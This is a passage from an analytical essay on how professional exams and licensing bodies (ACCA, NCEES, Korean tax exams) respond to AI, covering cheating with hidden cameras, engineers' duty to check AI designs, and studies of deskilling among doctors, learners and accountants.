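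ACCA's public case for ending remote exams is almost entirely about security. ACCA assumes that candidates should answer without AI and explains why it could no longer ensure they did. SAICA's reasons for the pre-release period are closer to validity, since they start from what a professional assignment is like. In its policy, CIPFA mostly discusses fairness and integrity, but it also says that honest work makes results "a true reflection of abilities". This is a validity reason, but an incomplete one, because getting good work out of an AI and correcting its mistakes is also an ability, and a public finance manager will probably need it.

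The two reasons call for different evidence. A body worried about cheating needs to know how often candidates cheat, how many of them a new measure would catch, and how it would burden other candidates. ACCA's students wanted something like this when they wondered whether pass rates would fall. A body that wants to measure unaided skill needs to show that accountants who have it do better work, including when they use AI, and even a secure exam centre cannot supply that evidence.

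A score can be evidence of unaided skill only if candidates worked unaided, so a body with good reasons to exclude AI still depends on its invigilators to enforce the ban.

### The Korean tax accountant exam

Candidates can cheat with AI even in an exam hall. *Korea sees first AI cheating admission by successful state exam candidate* (Lim, 2026) describes the overall top scorer in South Korea's 2026 national tax accountant exam. He answered 159 of the 160 questions correctly in the first stage in April and scored 663 out of 800 in the written second stage three months later. Only about 10% of applicants passed.

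On 15 November he confessed in a video. *Top tax accountant exam scorer admits to cheating using AI* (Jung, 2026) reports that he had photographed the questions with a miniature camera, sent the pictures to an AI and read its answers on a smartphone. He had used the same method in the first stage of the certified public accountant exam. The four proctors who supervised him over the two stages of the tax exam all said they had noticed nothing suspicious. The agency that runs the exam had at first found no concrete evidence against him.

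The invigilators did not catch him, and he might have escaped detection if he had not posted his scores on a forum for tax accountants and explained how he had supposedly taught himself. Experts replied that such a high mark in the first stage was close to impossible. A candidate with the same equipment could have avoided attention by deliberately answering a quarter of the questions wrongly. Detected cases are therefore likely to be the careless ones, and examiners can't use them to estimate how many others there are. Han makes a related point about the United States, where the small number of reports of cheating with smart glasses could mean either that security works or that cheats go undetected.

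The Korean response has concentrated on glasses. *South Korea to inspect glasses worn by exam candidates* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the government had staff inspect every pair worn at the national college entrance exam that week. The authorities had some reason to focus on glasses, since they had found six cases involving smart glasses in licensing exams by the end of October. *Lawmaker seeks $4.9 mil. budget to detect AI smart glasses cheating* (Jung, 2026) reports a proposal to spend 6.57 billion won on detectors and extra staff for licensing exams. Lim describes the tax candidate's device as AI glasses, but the candidate himself spoke of a miniature camera and a phone, and Jung's report of the confession says that glasses were not involved. Checking glasses would therefore not have stopped him, though searching his pockets, as Prometric does, might have.

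Other countries face the same problem. England's exams regulator has told exam boards that, before the school exams of summer 2027, they must train invigilators to spot wearable technology, according to Tes' *Exam boards race to train staff to stop cheating using wearable tech* (2026). Cameras are getting smaller and AI glasses harder to tell from ordinary ones, so the cost of a secure exam will probably keep rising. ACCA has more control over exam centres than it had over students' homes, but how much more depends on how thoroughly each centre searches candidates.

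Allowing AI because examiners can't keep it out would permit the Korean candidate's method, but his score would still be almost no evidence of whether he understood tax. Candidates could also smuggle in a better model than the one the examiner had allowed. If a ban becomes too hard to enforce in written exams, examiners who want to know what a person can do alone could question candidates face to face, where a long pause to read an answer off a phone is much harder to hide.

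## The US engineering exam and the engineer's duty to check AI work

Engineers began using machines for most of their arithmetic decades ago, and their exams were changed to reflect this. Candidates for a US engineering licence may use a calculator and search a digital handbook, but they may not use AI. Once qualified, they may use AI to design a building as long as they check the result and take responsibility for it. People who want AI allowed in exams often compare it to the calculator, and engineering is a good profession for testing that comparison.

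### The route to a licence

The state and territorial boards that license US engineers belong to the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes the exams. NCEES's *Manual of Policy and Position Statements* (2025) sets out the usual route:

1. The candidate takes an accredited engineering degree and passes the Fundamentals of Engineering (FE) exam, preferably before graduating. The exam has seven versions, including civil, chemical and mechanical engineering.
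2. She gains four years of engineering experience. NCEES recommends eight years for people with a related science degree, and 20 for people with no degree in the states that admit them.
3. She passes the Principles and Practice of Engineering (PE) exam in her own field. There are 24 of these, from nuclear engineering to naval architecture.

Candidates can increasingly take the last two steps in either order. About 36 jurisdictions let them sit the PE exam before they complete their experience, according to NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026). In most of the country, then, a pass doesn't have to reflect anything the candidate learned at work, and boards depend on references and records of experience to assess that learning.

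Candidates took 50,515 FE exams and 25,990 PE exams in the nine months to June 2026, both roughly 15% more than a year earlier (NCEES, *Licensure Exchange*, August 2026).

### What candidates may use

FE candidates have about three minutes for each question, and candidates for the civil engineering PE exam have about six. They may use only the reference material that NCEES supplies, which is a searchable PDF handbook and, in some exams, the field's design standards. That rule excludes language models, textbooks and the candidate's own notes.

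NCEES has long limited candidates to a few scientific calculator models from Casio, Hewlett-Packard and Texas Instruments, to stop anyone from storing or transmitting exam questions. Some of these calculators can solve simultaneous equations and evaluate integrals, which earlier generations of candidates did by hand.

Like UpToDate in the internists' exam, the handbook helps a candidate who knows what to look for. NCEES has a strong financial reason to keep its questions away from outside AI tools. It estimates that replacing one question costs $4,267, and has set aside $8.28 million in case the whole collection leaks. As with ABIM, that concern would largely disappear if NCEES ran a model inside its own exam software. The more important question is whether the model would leave the candidate any work to do.

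### How far the calculator comparison goes

Consider a floor beam that spans six metres and rests on a wall at each end. To choose its size, an engineer first needs the largest bending moment, a measure of how strongly the load bends the beam. For an evenly spread load, the formula is

M = wL²/8,

where w is the load on each metre of the beam and L is its length. Suppose the beam supports a strip of office floor three metres wide. US standards allow about 2.4 kilonewtons per square metre for people and furniture in an office, so w is 7.2 and M is 32.4 kilonewton-metres, before adding the weight of the floor itself.

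A calculator does the multiplication, but the engineer has to know that the formula applies. If the beam stuck out from one wall like a balcony, the formula would not apply and the moment would be four times as large. She also has to know what the room is for. If it will hold library bookshelves, the standard load is about three times as high, and M rises to 97.2.

Design software does much more. The engineer describes the frame, its supports and the loads, and the program works out the forces, proposes a size for each beam and checks it against the building code. She no longer has to choose the formula, but she still has to describe the building correctly. An AI model that produces a whole design from a written brief can also decide on the frame, supports and loads.

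| Decision | With a calculator | With design software | With AI that designs the whole floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What load the room needs | Engineer | Engineer | AI, unless the engineer specifies it |
| How the beams are supported | Engineer | Engineer | AI, unless the engineer specifies it |
| Which formula to use | Engineer | Software | AI |
| Arithmetic | Calculator | Software | AI |
| Size of each beam | Engineer | Software, with the engineer's approval | AI |
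| Whether to accept the design | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer |

Examiners could safely allow calculators because they no longer needed evidence that candidates could do long multiplication. A candidate who does not understand a question about a beam will not know what to type into a calculator, so in Peh and colleagues' terms the calculator's AI floor is close to zero. A current language model can read the question and would very probably answer most of the exam correctly, so its floor is high.

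Design software poses a harder problem for defenders of the exam. An exam question usually has to state the span, the supports and the use of the room so that it has a single right answer. It therefore gives candidates many of the facts that a working engineer has to establish herself, and asks for a calculation that her software would do. This mismatch existed before language models, but AI makes it larger.

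### The position statement of August 2025

NCEES adopted a position statement on AI at its annual meeting in August 2025, which 67 of its 69 member boards attended, according to NCEES (2025). The purpose was to address ethical concerns and ensure that engineers use AI responsibly as it develops, as the October issue of NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2025) explains. The statement sets out several duties:

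- Licensed engineers keep ultimate responsibility for decisions. AI may assist their judgement but not replace it.
- They must not use AI to practise outside their own competence.
- They must assess AI output critically, "performing independent checks to confirm accuracy and reliability" before anyone relies on it.
- The results should be verifiable, with a record of the methods, data sources and assumptions.
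- Engineers should keep learning what AI can and cannot do in their field.

The statement is not law, and in it NCEES asks the state boards to develop their own rules or guidelines. Kinney, executive director of the Texas board, had already concluded in 2024 that existing law and rules covered AI software adequately. North Carolina's licensing board had approved its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) a month before the NCEES statement. The guidelines make engineers fully responsible for their work, no matter how much of it AI did, and require them to keep calculations, drawings, inputs and outputs as proof of their supervision. In January 2026 the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors (2026) sent the NCEES statement to its licensees and encouraged them to consider how it applied to their work.

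The *December 2025 Licensure Exchange* (2025), NCEES's newsletter, published an article by Michael Sims of the Texas board advising licensing boards on the proper and ethical use of AI. The article is not formal policy. Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's board, summarises Sims's position in the June issue of *Licensure Exchange* (2026) as allowing engineers to use AI, with guardrails, if they remain responsible for the work.

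Cornett argues that investigators handling a complaint against an engineer should ask not only whether the engineer used AI, but also whether it was the right tool and whether the engineer used it properly and oversaw it. These are sensible questions, but investigators usually ask them after a complaint, when a contractor may already have built from the drawings. Cornett also recommends that firms start by using AI for tasks such as scheduling and summaries before using it in design.

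### Responsible charge

An engineer who puts her seal on a design takes legal responsibility for it. The law requires her to have been in "responsible charge" of the work. NCEES's model law, a template for state legislation, has long defined this as direct control and personal supervision, but definitions vary between states.

The engineer does not have to do all the work herself. Licensed engineers have always sealed designs that junior colleagues prepared under their supervision, and Cornett's slogan for AI is "supervise your intern, monitor your AI." The comparison is useful up to a point, but a supervisor learns over months which mistakes a junior tends to make, and a junior can't produce ten complete designs in an afternoon. If AI does, the engineer's time for checking limits how many designs she can seal.

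It is also unclear whether checking is enough. The National Society of Professional Engineers, the main professional body for licensed engineers, holds that reviewing finished drawings without having taken part in the design is not responsible charge. On that view, an engineer who gives AI a brief and receives a complete design could fail in her duty even if she reviewed it well. She would have to set the loads, choose the type of structure and direct the work as it developed. Zana Raybon, director of Florida's engineering board, asks in a column whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something an algorithm produced (FBPE, 2025). The NCEES statement does not settle this, because it requires oversight and checking without specifying how early the engineer must be involved.

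Suppose a council wants to turn an office floor into a library, and AI produces the design. To meet the NCEES statement and North Carolina's guidelines, the engineer would need to do roughly the following:

1. Work out from the brief what the floor has to carry and which code applies, ideally before reading the AI's calculations.
2. Compare this with what the AI assumed. If it kept the office load, she should find the error here.
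3. Recalculate the most heavily loaded beams by hand or with separate software.
4. Look for what the AI left out, such as whether the existing columns and foundations can take the weight of the books.
5. Keep a record of the inputs, the output, her checks and her changes.

An engineer checking an AI's design needs to know its assumptions. If the AI reports only the beam sizes, she has to reconstruct the loads herself and may save little time. She does not need to know how the model arrived at the design, because whether a beam is strong enough does not depend on how its size was chosen.

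### Why an exam without AI still tests part of this

The exam tests whether an engineer can calculate and apply codes without AI, but once qualified she has a duty to judge AI's work. Monica Gilmore, who runs Mississippi's licensing board, nearly raises this problem in the April issue of NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026). She notes that engineers answer for whatever they seal, and asks, "Is that accountability enough?" An engineer who is accountable has a reason to check a design made by AI, but she may still lack the ability to do it.

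The exam's defenders have a better reply here than in medicine or law, because engineers normally check a design by independent calculation. Someone who knows the beam formula can tell in a minute that a moment of 3 kilonewton-metres is far too low for the office floor. The NCEES statement requires independent checks, and a person who can't calculate without AI can't make them, except by asking another AI. The ban on using AI outside one's competence also supports the exam, since the engineer must already understand the kind of design she is sealing. An exam in unaided calculation therefore tests a skill she will need every time she checks AI's work.

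That is a good reason to keep the exam, but it doesn't show that the exam is sufficient. If the engineer in the library example starts from the AI's figure of 2.4 kilonewtons per square metre, she will get 32.4, agree with the AI and approve a floor that is far too weak. Her calculation is correct, but it uses the AI's wrong load. The exam can test whether she can find the library load in a design standard, but at work she has to doubt the AI's figure without a question to prompt her.

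Engineers, like lawyers, have to decide what to check. A poor choice can have severe consequences even when no AI is involved. In March 2018 a pedestrian bridge under construction at Florida International University collapsed and killed six people. The National Transportation Safety Board found errors in the designers' calculations. Another firm had checked the design independently, but its engineers had analysed neither the connection that failed nor the intermediate stages of construction, although they could presumably have done those calculations.

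NCEES tells universities that the FE exam's main purpose is to assess "minimal technical competencies", and that they need other assessments for critical thought. The PE exam is more demanding, but in both exams candidates solve problems that the examiners have already defined.

### When the exam could change

NCEES says it reviews the content of the FE exam every six to eight years. Its latest survey of engineers and faculty ran from January to April 2026. On that schedule, the next would be between 2032 and 2034. The PE exams have separate practice analyses, so the exam in one field can be updated for AI before the others. *Notice of Future Changes to NCEES Exams and Supporting Materials* (Dekle, 2026) reminds boards of new specifications for the architectural engineering exam in October 2026 and new design standards for the civil engineering exams in April 2027.

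In its survey for the nuclear engineering exam, which closed in June, NCEES asked what an engineer with four to six years' experience needs to do and know to protect the public, rather than what such engineers usually do. This avoids one weakness of practice analysis, because respondents could say that checking AI output was essential even if most of their colleagues did it badly.

NCEES appears to have taken no formal decision about AI in the exams in 2026. The agenda for its August meeting had 96 motions, and none of their titles mentions AI, though many give only the number of a rule. The committee on exam policy had six tasks that year, none about AI. NCEES reports that its education committee suggested a course for licensed engineers on AI and responsible charge, and a database of what each state allows. NCEES must give boards a year's notice before it changes an exam's format, so even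 a quick decision to supply an AI model would take effect in late 2027 at the earliest.

Samuel Wilson, who became the council's president in August 2026, also warned of criminals who use AI to steal engineers' identities. State boards report a rise in fake seals on work that clients buy through freelance websites. In these cases the licence does not protect the public, because no licensed engineer has seen the design.

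### Chartered engineers in the UK

British engineers generally do not need a licence, so chartered status is a certification. The Engineering Council sets the standard, and professional institutions assess candidates against it. Candidates submit evidence of their work in five areas, including technical knowledge, problem solving and professional commitment, and experienced engineers then interview them about it. Most institutions set no written exam at this stage, but the Institution of Structural Engineers also makes candidates design a structure under exam conditions.

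The fourth edition of the Engineering Council's standard dates from 2020, before ChatGPT, and has no separate AI requirement. AI can still come up indirectly, because candidates have to justify decisions they were responsible for. An interviewer could ask the designer of the library floor where the load came from, how she confirmed the software's results and what she would change if the shelves were moved together. A candidate who had simply passed on an AI's design would probably struggle to answer. These questions are much closer to the duty of responsible charge than a calculation with all the facts supplied.

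Unlike the exam, the interview lets candidates choose which projects to present, so interviewers hear about the mistakes candidates caught but not the ones they missed. Interviewers may also differ in how strict they are. Candidates currently take about 35,000 PE exams a year, so an hour with two interviewers for each would take 70,000 hours of engineers' time, not counting the time needed to read the evidence.

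The two systems nevertheless recognise each other. NCEES reported in 2025 that it had implemented an agreement with the UK that makes it easier for engineers to qualify in both countries, though each US state decides whether to adopt it. A policy amendment proposed in 2026 describes such agreements as recognising "substantial equivalence" between licensing systems.

Elizabeth Beckett, then president of NCEES, suggested in June 2026 that a licensing system designed today might combine exams with portfolios like those in the UK, and put more weight on how people apply their knowledge. She did not give AI as a reason, but it strengthens her case. NCEES already publishes a common format for recording candidates' experience. State boards could use it to ask for an example of a design that software or AI got wrong, with the calculation that exposed the error. A supervisor who was there could confirm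 the account.

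## What happens to unaided skill after working with AI

The best reason for examining engineers without AI is that they need unaided skill to check its output, but this reason holds only if the skill lasts. An engineer who passes her exams at 27 may then let software and AI do her calculations for forty years, and no study appears to have followed engineers or lawyers long enough to find out what they forget. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, because doctors repeat the same procedure thousands of times and hospitals record what the doctors find.

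### Colonoscopy in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards. AI for colonoscopy marks anything on the live video that looks like a growth.

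Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 as part of a clinical trial. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had AI. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the system arrived and the three months after (Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). In the second period, the doctors were also using AI on other days. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years' experience on average.

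| | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Examinations that found cancer | 6 | 8 |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The width of the interval comes from the sizes of the two groups. The standard error of a difference between two rates is

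SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂),

where p is the rate in each group and n the number of examinations. Here it is 2.3 points, and the interval extends about twice that far on either side of 6.0. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the fall, but the true effect could be anything from slight to severe.

The fall seems to have been mainly in less dangerous growths. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, and these are the kind most likely to become cancerous. But advanced adenomas are rare, so the study could easily have missed a moderate decline in how often doctors found them.

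### Objections and replies

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of anything else that changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 once the AI arrived. Tired or hurried doctors would find fewer adenomas whether or not they had ever used AI. Workload is the hardest objection to dismiss because the study did not report, as Zhou notes, how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which would be the obvious way to check for rushing.

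The patients also differed, with women making up 62% of the first group and 55% of the second. This can't explain the fall in detection, because men are more likely to have adenomas and a larger share of men should have raised the rate. When the researchers adjusted for age, sex and other measured differences, the odds of finding an adenoma after the AI arrived were still only 0.69 times the earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). Unmeasured differences remain possible, since nobody randomly assigned patients to the earlier or later period. Zhou adds that it isn't clear whether all the later patients examined without AI had been randomly assigned to go without it.

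Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that their habits may have changed instead. An earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues offers some support for this, since doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when they had AI. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's marker may search less actively without it. This would harm her patients as much as forgetting what an adenoma looks like, but she could probably recover much faster.

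Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation in their letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to something else, such as exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They call this skill reallocation, and think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals let doctors lose the skills they need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. This is plausible in general, but the Polish figures don't show what the doctors gained in return.

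The Polish researchers acknowledged that factors other than AI may have influenced the findings, according to Healthcare in Europe. In a reply printed with the letter from van de Sande and colleagues, they called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials. They offered no new data on workload.

However, they maintained that if using AI had made the doctors in randomised trials worse at working unaided, the trials would have exaggerated its benefit. A review of 44 of these trials found an average adenoma detection rate of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it. If the doctors would have found adenomas in 39.7% of patients before they ever used AI, three of the eight percentage points would come from deskilling.

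### Japan and Norway

A longer Japanese study, by Okumura and colleagues (2025), found no such loss. It followed one hospital from the start of 2021 to the end of 2023. Half of the hospital's endoscopy rooms had AI, and the researchers matched patients examined with it to similar patients examined without it. The study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). In the rooms without AI, doctors whose earlier detection rate was at least 25% kept improving, while those with lower rates showed no significant change.

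In February 2026, Henry and East pointed out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that, in the same data, doctors found invasive cancer at a rate of 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it. The doctors also found more large adenomas without AI. Henry and East suggest that the AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths.

The Japanese researchers' *Reply to Henry and East* notes that there were only 47 cancers, with an average size of about two centimetres. Growths that large are easy to see without help, so the researchers think it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in some way the matching missed. That seems right, since even a distracted doctor should notice most cancers of that size. Henry and East's broader point about measurement is harder to answer. The adenoma detection rate is useful because it reflects how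 thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel, and it may stop doing so if AI raises it by finding tiny growths. The Japanese researchers agree that nobody yet knows whether AI-assisted detection prevents cancers, and that their finding of no deskilling should be interpreted cautiously.

In Poland, doctors did 47% of the later examinations without AI, and in Japan half of the rooms had none, so how often they worked without it is unlikely to explain why the results differ. The length of the studies is a better explanation. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* that doctors tend to improve over three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI. A three-month comparison avoids that problem but is more sensitive to a busy season or to the disruption of installing a new system. The Japanese doctors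 also had a wider range of skill, and those who kept improving may have been the ones who would have improved anyway.

Pedersen and colleagues ran a trial at three Norwegian clinics, with 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres, a measure that does not require a laboratory to identify the growth. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study.

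| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The interval narrowly excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, although the two studies counted different growths. The inexperienced doctors' result is less certain because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

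The Norwegian researchers suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary. When the Polish doctors did their unaided examinations, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied much on AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

The colonoscopy studies therefore make a temporary lapse in attention more plausible than a lasting loss of skill. But they don't cover doctors who have AI for every examination, as many soon will. The Polish and Japanese doctors still did about half of their examinations unaided, and none of the Norwegian doctors did more than about 300 with AI. A doctor who always had AI would, over ten years, get much less practice at working without it.

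### People who learn with AI

The colonoscopy evidence on trainees is thin but fairly encouraging. In Norway the inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI and were no worse afterwards. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI went on to do better on quality measures than those who trained conventionally. However, the study included only six doctors and did not assign them at random.

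Randomised experiments outside medicine give more reason for concern. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments. In the first, one group solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar. GPT-5 had been given the correct answers. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems. The other group did all 15 alone. The AI group got 57% of the last three right, compared with 74% for the other group.

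Some of that gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who couldn't do fractions could reach three by copying from the AI, so more of them stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with a short test before the AI was available, and the gap shrank from 17 points to six. The third experiment found a gap of 13 points in reading comprehension.

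*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 704 people that had a different result. The assistant explained how to approach each problem and gave a complete answer only when asked for one. People who had practised with it did slightly worse on the unaided test than people who had practised alone, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

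| Experiment | People compared | Test score after practice with AI | Test score after practice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% |
| Maier and colleagues, fractions | 283 | 62% | 65% |

The most likely reason for the difference is how people used the AI. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61% of the AI group said they used it mainly to get answers, and they scored 65% on the test. Those who asked for hints or clarification scored 76%, almost the same as people who had practised alone. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, fewer than 40% of the people with the ordinary assistant ever asked for a complete answer. Participants chose how to use the AI, so these comparisons don't prove that asking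 for answers lowered scores. But the groups in the Liu experiment had scored about the same on the test beforehand, which makes it less likely that the weaker participants were the ones who asked for answers.

Maier and colleagues also tested a way to reduce copying. After each problem, some participants saw a short description of how they had used the assistant and what this meant for their practice. They requested fewer complete answers than participants who had the assistant without this feedback, and scored higher on the test (67% against 62%). The feedback may only have brought them back to the level of people who never had AI. Awarding more points for solving problems with less help made no significant difference.

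Liu and colleagues also measured persistence by counting how often people skipped a problem. In the first experiment, people who had used AI skipped 20% of the test problems, and the others skipped 11%. The difference in the second experiment was smaller and not statistically significant, but it reappeared in the reading test. Skipping did not reduce participants' pay. A candidate whose licence was at stake would try harder, so much of this effect would not show up in an exam. It could still matter at work, where a tired accountant can skip a calculation.

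In the experiment closest to professional work, Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a fairly large effect (0.74 standard deviations). The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster, partly because some of them spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

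The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). The programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, so they had more practice. This is worrying for professions that expect people to check AI's work, because debugging is the programming skill closest to that kind of checking. Most participants had at least seven years' experience, so people can fail to acquire a skill long after their training ends.

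Again, some ways of using AI seemed to do little harm. Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort the AI group into six patterns of use. People who had the AI write all the code, relied on it more as they went along, or repeatedly asked it to fix errors averaged below 40% on the quiz. Those who asked only about concepts, requested explanations along with the code, or asked follow-up questions about code it had written averaged between 65% and 86%. Each pattern included only two to seven people, so these figures are suggestive at best. Both researchers did the study at Anthropic, which sells AI for programming and has no obvious interest in finding that it impairs learning.

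AI can also help people learn when it acts as a coach. *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths* combines 12 randomised trials of clinical training on simulators. Trainees who learned invasive procedures with AI did better than those taught traditionally, but there was no significant difference for assessment and diagnosis. Many of the AI systems monitored trainees' performance and gave feedback, so trainees still had to do the procedure themselves. In *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training*, a small trial with first-year residents, those who combined AI with teaching from staff did best, but they also had extra sessions with their teachers, which may account for much of the gain.

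The effect on unaided skill therefore seems to depend on whether the AI does the part of the work that the learner needs to practise. The fractions and programming experiments each lasted at most a little over an hour, and the researchers tested people straight afterwards. The results don't show how large the effect would be after a three-year training contract in which a junior accountant has AI every day.

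### Seven years of automated accounting

There is one detailed account of what happened to accountants over a longer period. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied a Northern European firm, which they call AccComp, that had used specialised software for fixed assets such as buildings and machinery and then withdrawn it.

The task is harder than it sounds because companies often depreciate an asset at one rate in their accounts and another for tax. Suppose a machine costs €100,000. The company writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts, while the tax rules let it deduct 25% of the remaining value each year. The machine's value in the accounts exceeds its value for tax by €15,000 after one year and €23,750 after two. Somebody has to track this difference for every asset, because it is very difficult to reconstruct years later.

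From 2008, AccComp's software did all this automatically and produced reports in the format of the official tax form. It worked so well that the accountants stopped checking its reports before submitting them, and they rarely looked at its explanations of the calculations. One accountant pasted its suggested replies into answers to the tax office. The firm made one employee responsible for keeping up with the rules and encouraged the others to attend training, but it never tested whether they could still do the work.

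In 2015 the firm replaced the software with a general system that lacked these functions. The employee who knew the rules left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why the balance sheet figures didn't match. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences, because the accountants hadn't realised that the old software had been doing this. The firm had to bring in consultants from the software supplier to reconstruct the figures.

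The case includes both deskilling and failure to acquire skill. Sue, an accountant with long experience of fixed assets, had lost confidence in how to do the task. Amy and Mary had joined the department around when the software arrived and had never learned the more difficult parts. Before the software disappeared, all three could produce correct tax reports, so nobody could tell from their work which of them had ever known how to do the task themselves.

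The evidence is limited because the researchers relied on 25 interviews with 16 people and had no test of what the accountants could do in 2008. The firm may also be unusual, since the researchers discovered its problem by accident while studying something else. Unlike a language model, the software followed fixed rules and was almost always right. Its reliability may have made the loss of skill worse, because the accountants had few errors to keep them alert. As AI makes fewer mistakes, accountants who use it will have less practice at finding them and less reason to look for them.

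The managers at AccComp eventually insisted that accountants understand fixed assets themselves. A firm could instead decide to depend on good software permanently, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that losing an obsolete skill does no harm. But AccComp's accountants were still legally responsible for their clients' records, as an engineer who seals an AI's design is for that design.

### Entry exams and repeated tests

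An entry exam without AI should catch a trainee who has let AI write all her code or prepare all her tax reports, because the people who copied answers in the experiments did badly when they had to work alone. But examiners can't rely on candidates to obey the ban. In two online pilot studies by Shen and Tamkin, 25% to 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, even though they had no licence at stake.

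The qualifying exam comes too early to detect deskilling. Sue would have passed a test on fixed assets in 2008 and might have failed it in 2015. The exam also misses skills that professionals needed to learn after qualifying but left to the software, as Amy and Mary did. Finding either problem requires testing practising professionals without AI. Identifying deskilling also requires an earlier result, because a low score alone doesn't show whether someone lost the skill or never had it.

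Most professions do not regularly test unaided skill. Lawyers, accountants and engineers usually keep their licences by attending courses. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) tests doctors repeatedly but lets them use references and, within limits, AI, so their scores could hold steady while their unaided skill declined.

One alternative to testing is to use records of ordinary work. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and schedule periods in which doctors work with the AI switched off. These records would reveal changes in habits as well as loss of knowledge. A doctor who knows she is being tested will search the screen carefully, even if she doesn't usually do so.

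Ordinary results vary a great deal by chance, so it takes many cases to detect a decline in one doctor's skill. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a doctor's detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations before the fall and 820 after it. The Polish doctors each did about 290 examinations a year once the AI arrived, so even if they did every one unaided, collecting each set of 820 would take nearly three years. Hospitals could detect a decline across a whole department much sooner, but they would not know which doctors needed help.

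A test could measure an individual's unaided skill more quickly. Examiners could show every doctor the same recordings, most of them containing a growth that experts had already confirmed, so that scores would not depend on which patients happened to come in. An accountant could prepare a set of depreciation figures, and an engineer could size a beam. Examiners would have to change the tasks often enough that people could not remember the answers, while keeping them equally difficult.

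To find out whether a profession is losing its skills, a regulator could invite a random sample of licence holders to take an unaided test every two years, with no consequences for their licences. This would be cheaper than a compulsory exam for every licence holder and would probably meet less resistance. The main risk is that people who feared they had lost their skills would decline, which would make the profession look more skilled than it is.

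A fall in unaided scores would not prove that AI caused it, because people also forget what they don't need and lose some abilities with age. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) argues that data on AI use alone cannot settle the question, since they show which tasks people complete but not whether they could complete them independently. Fan proposes linking records of people's AI use, with their consent, to independent assessments of what they can do without it. Researchers would also randomly vary whether the AI gave answers, hints or feedback. A board could likewise check whether scores had fallen further among professionals who used AI more.

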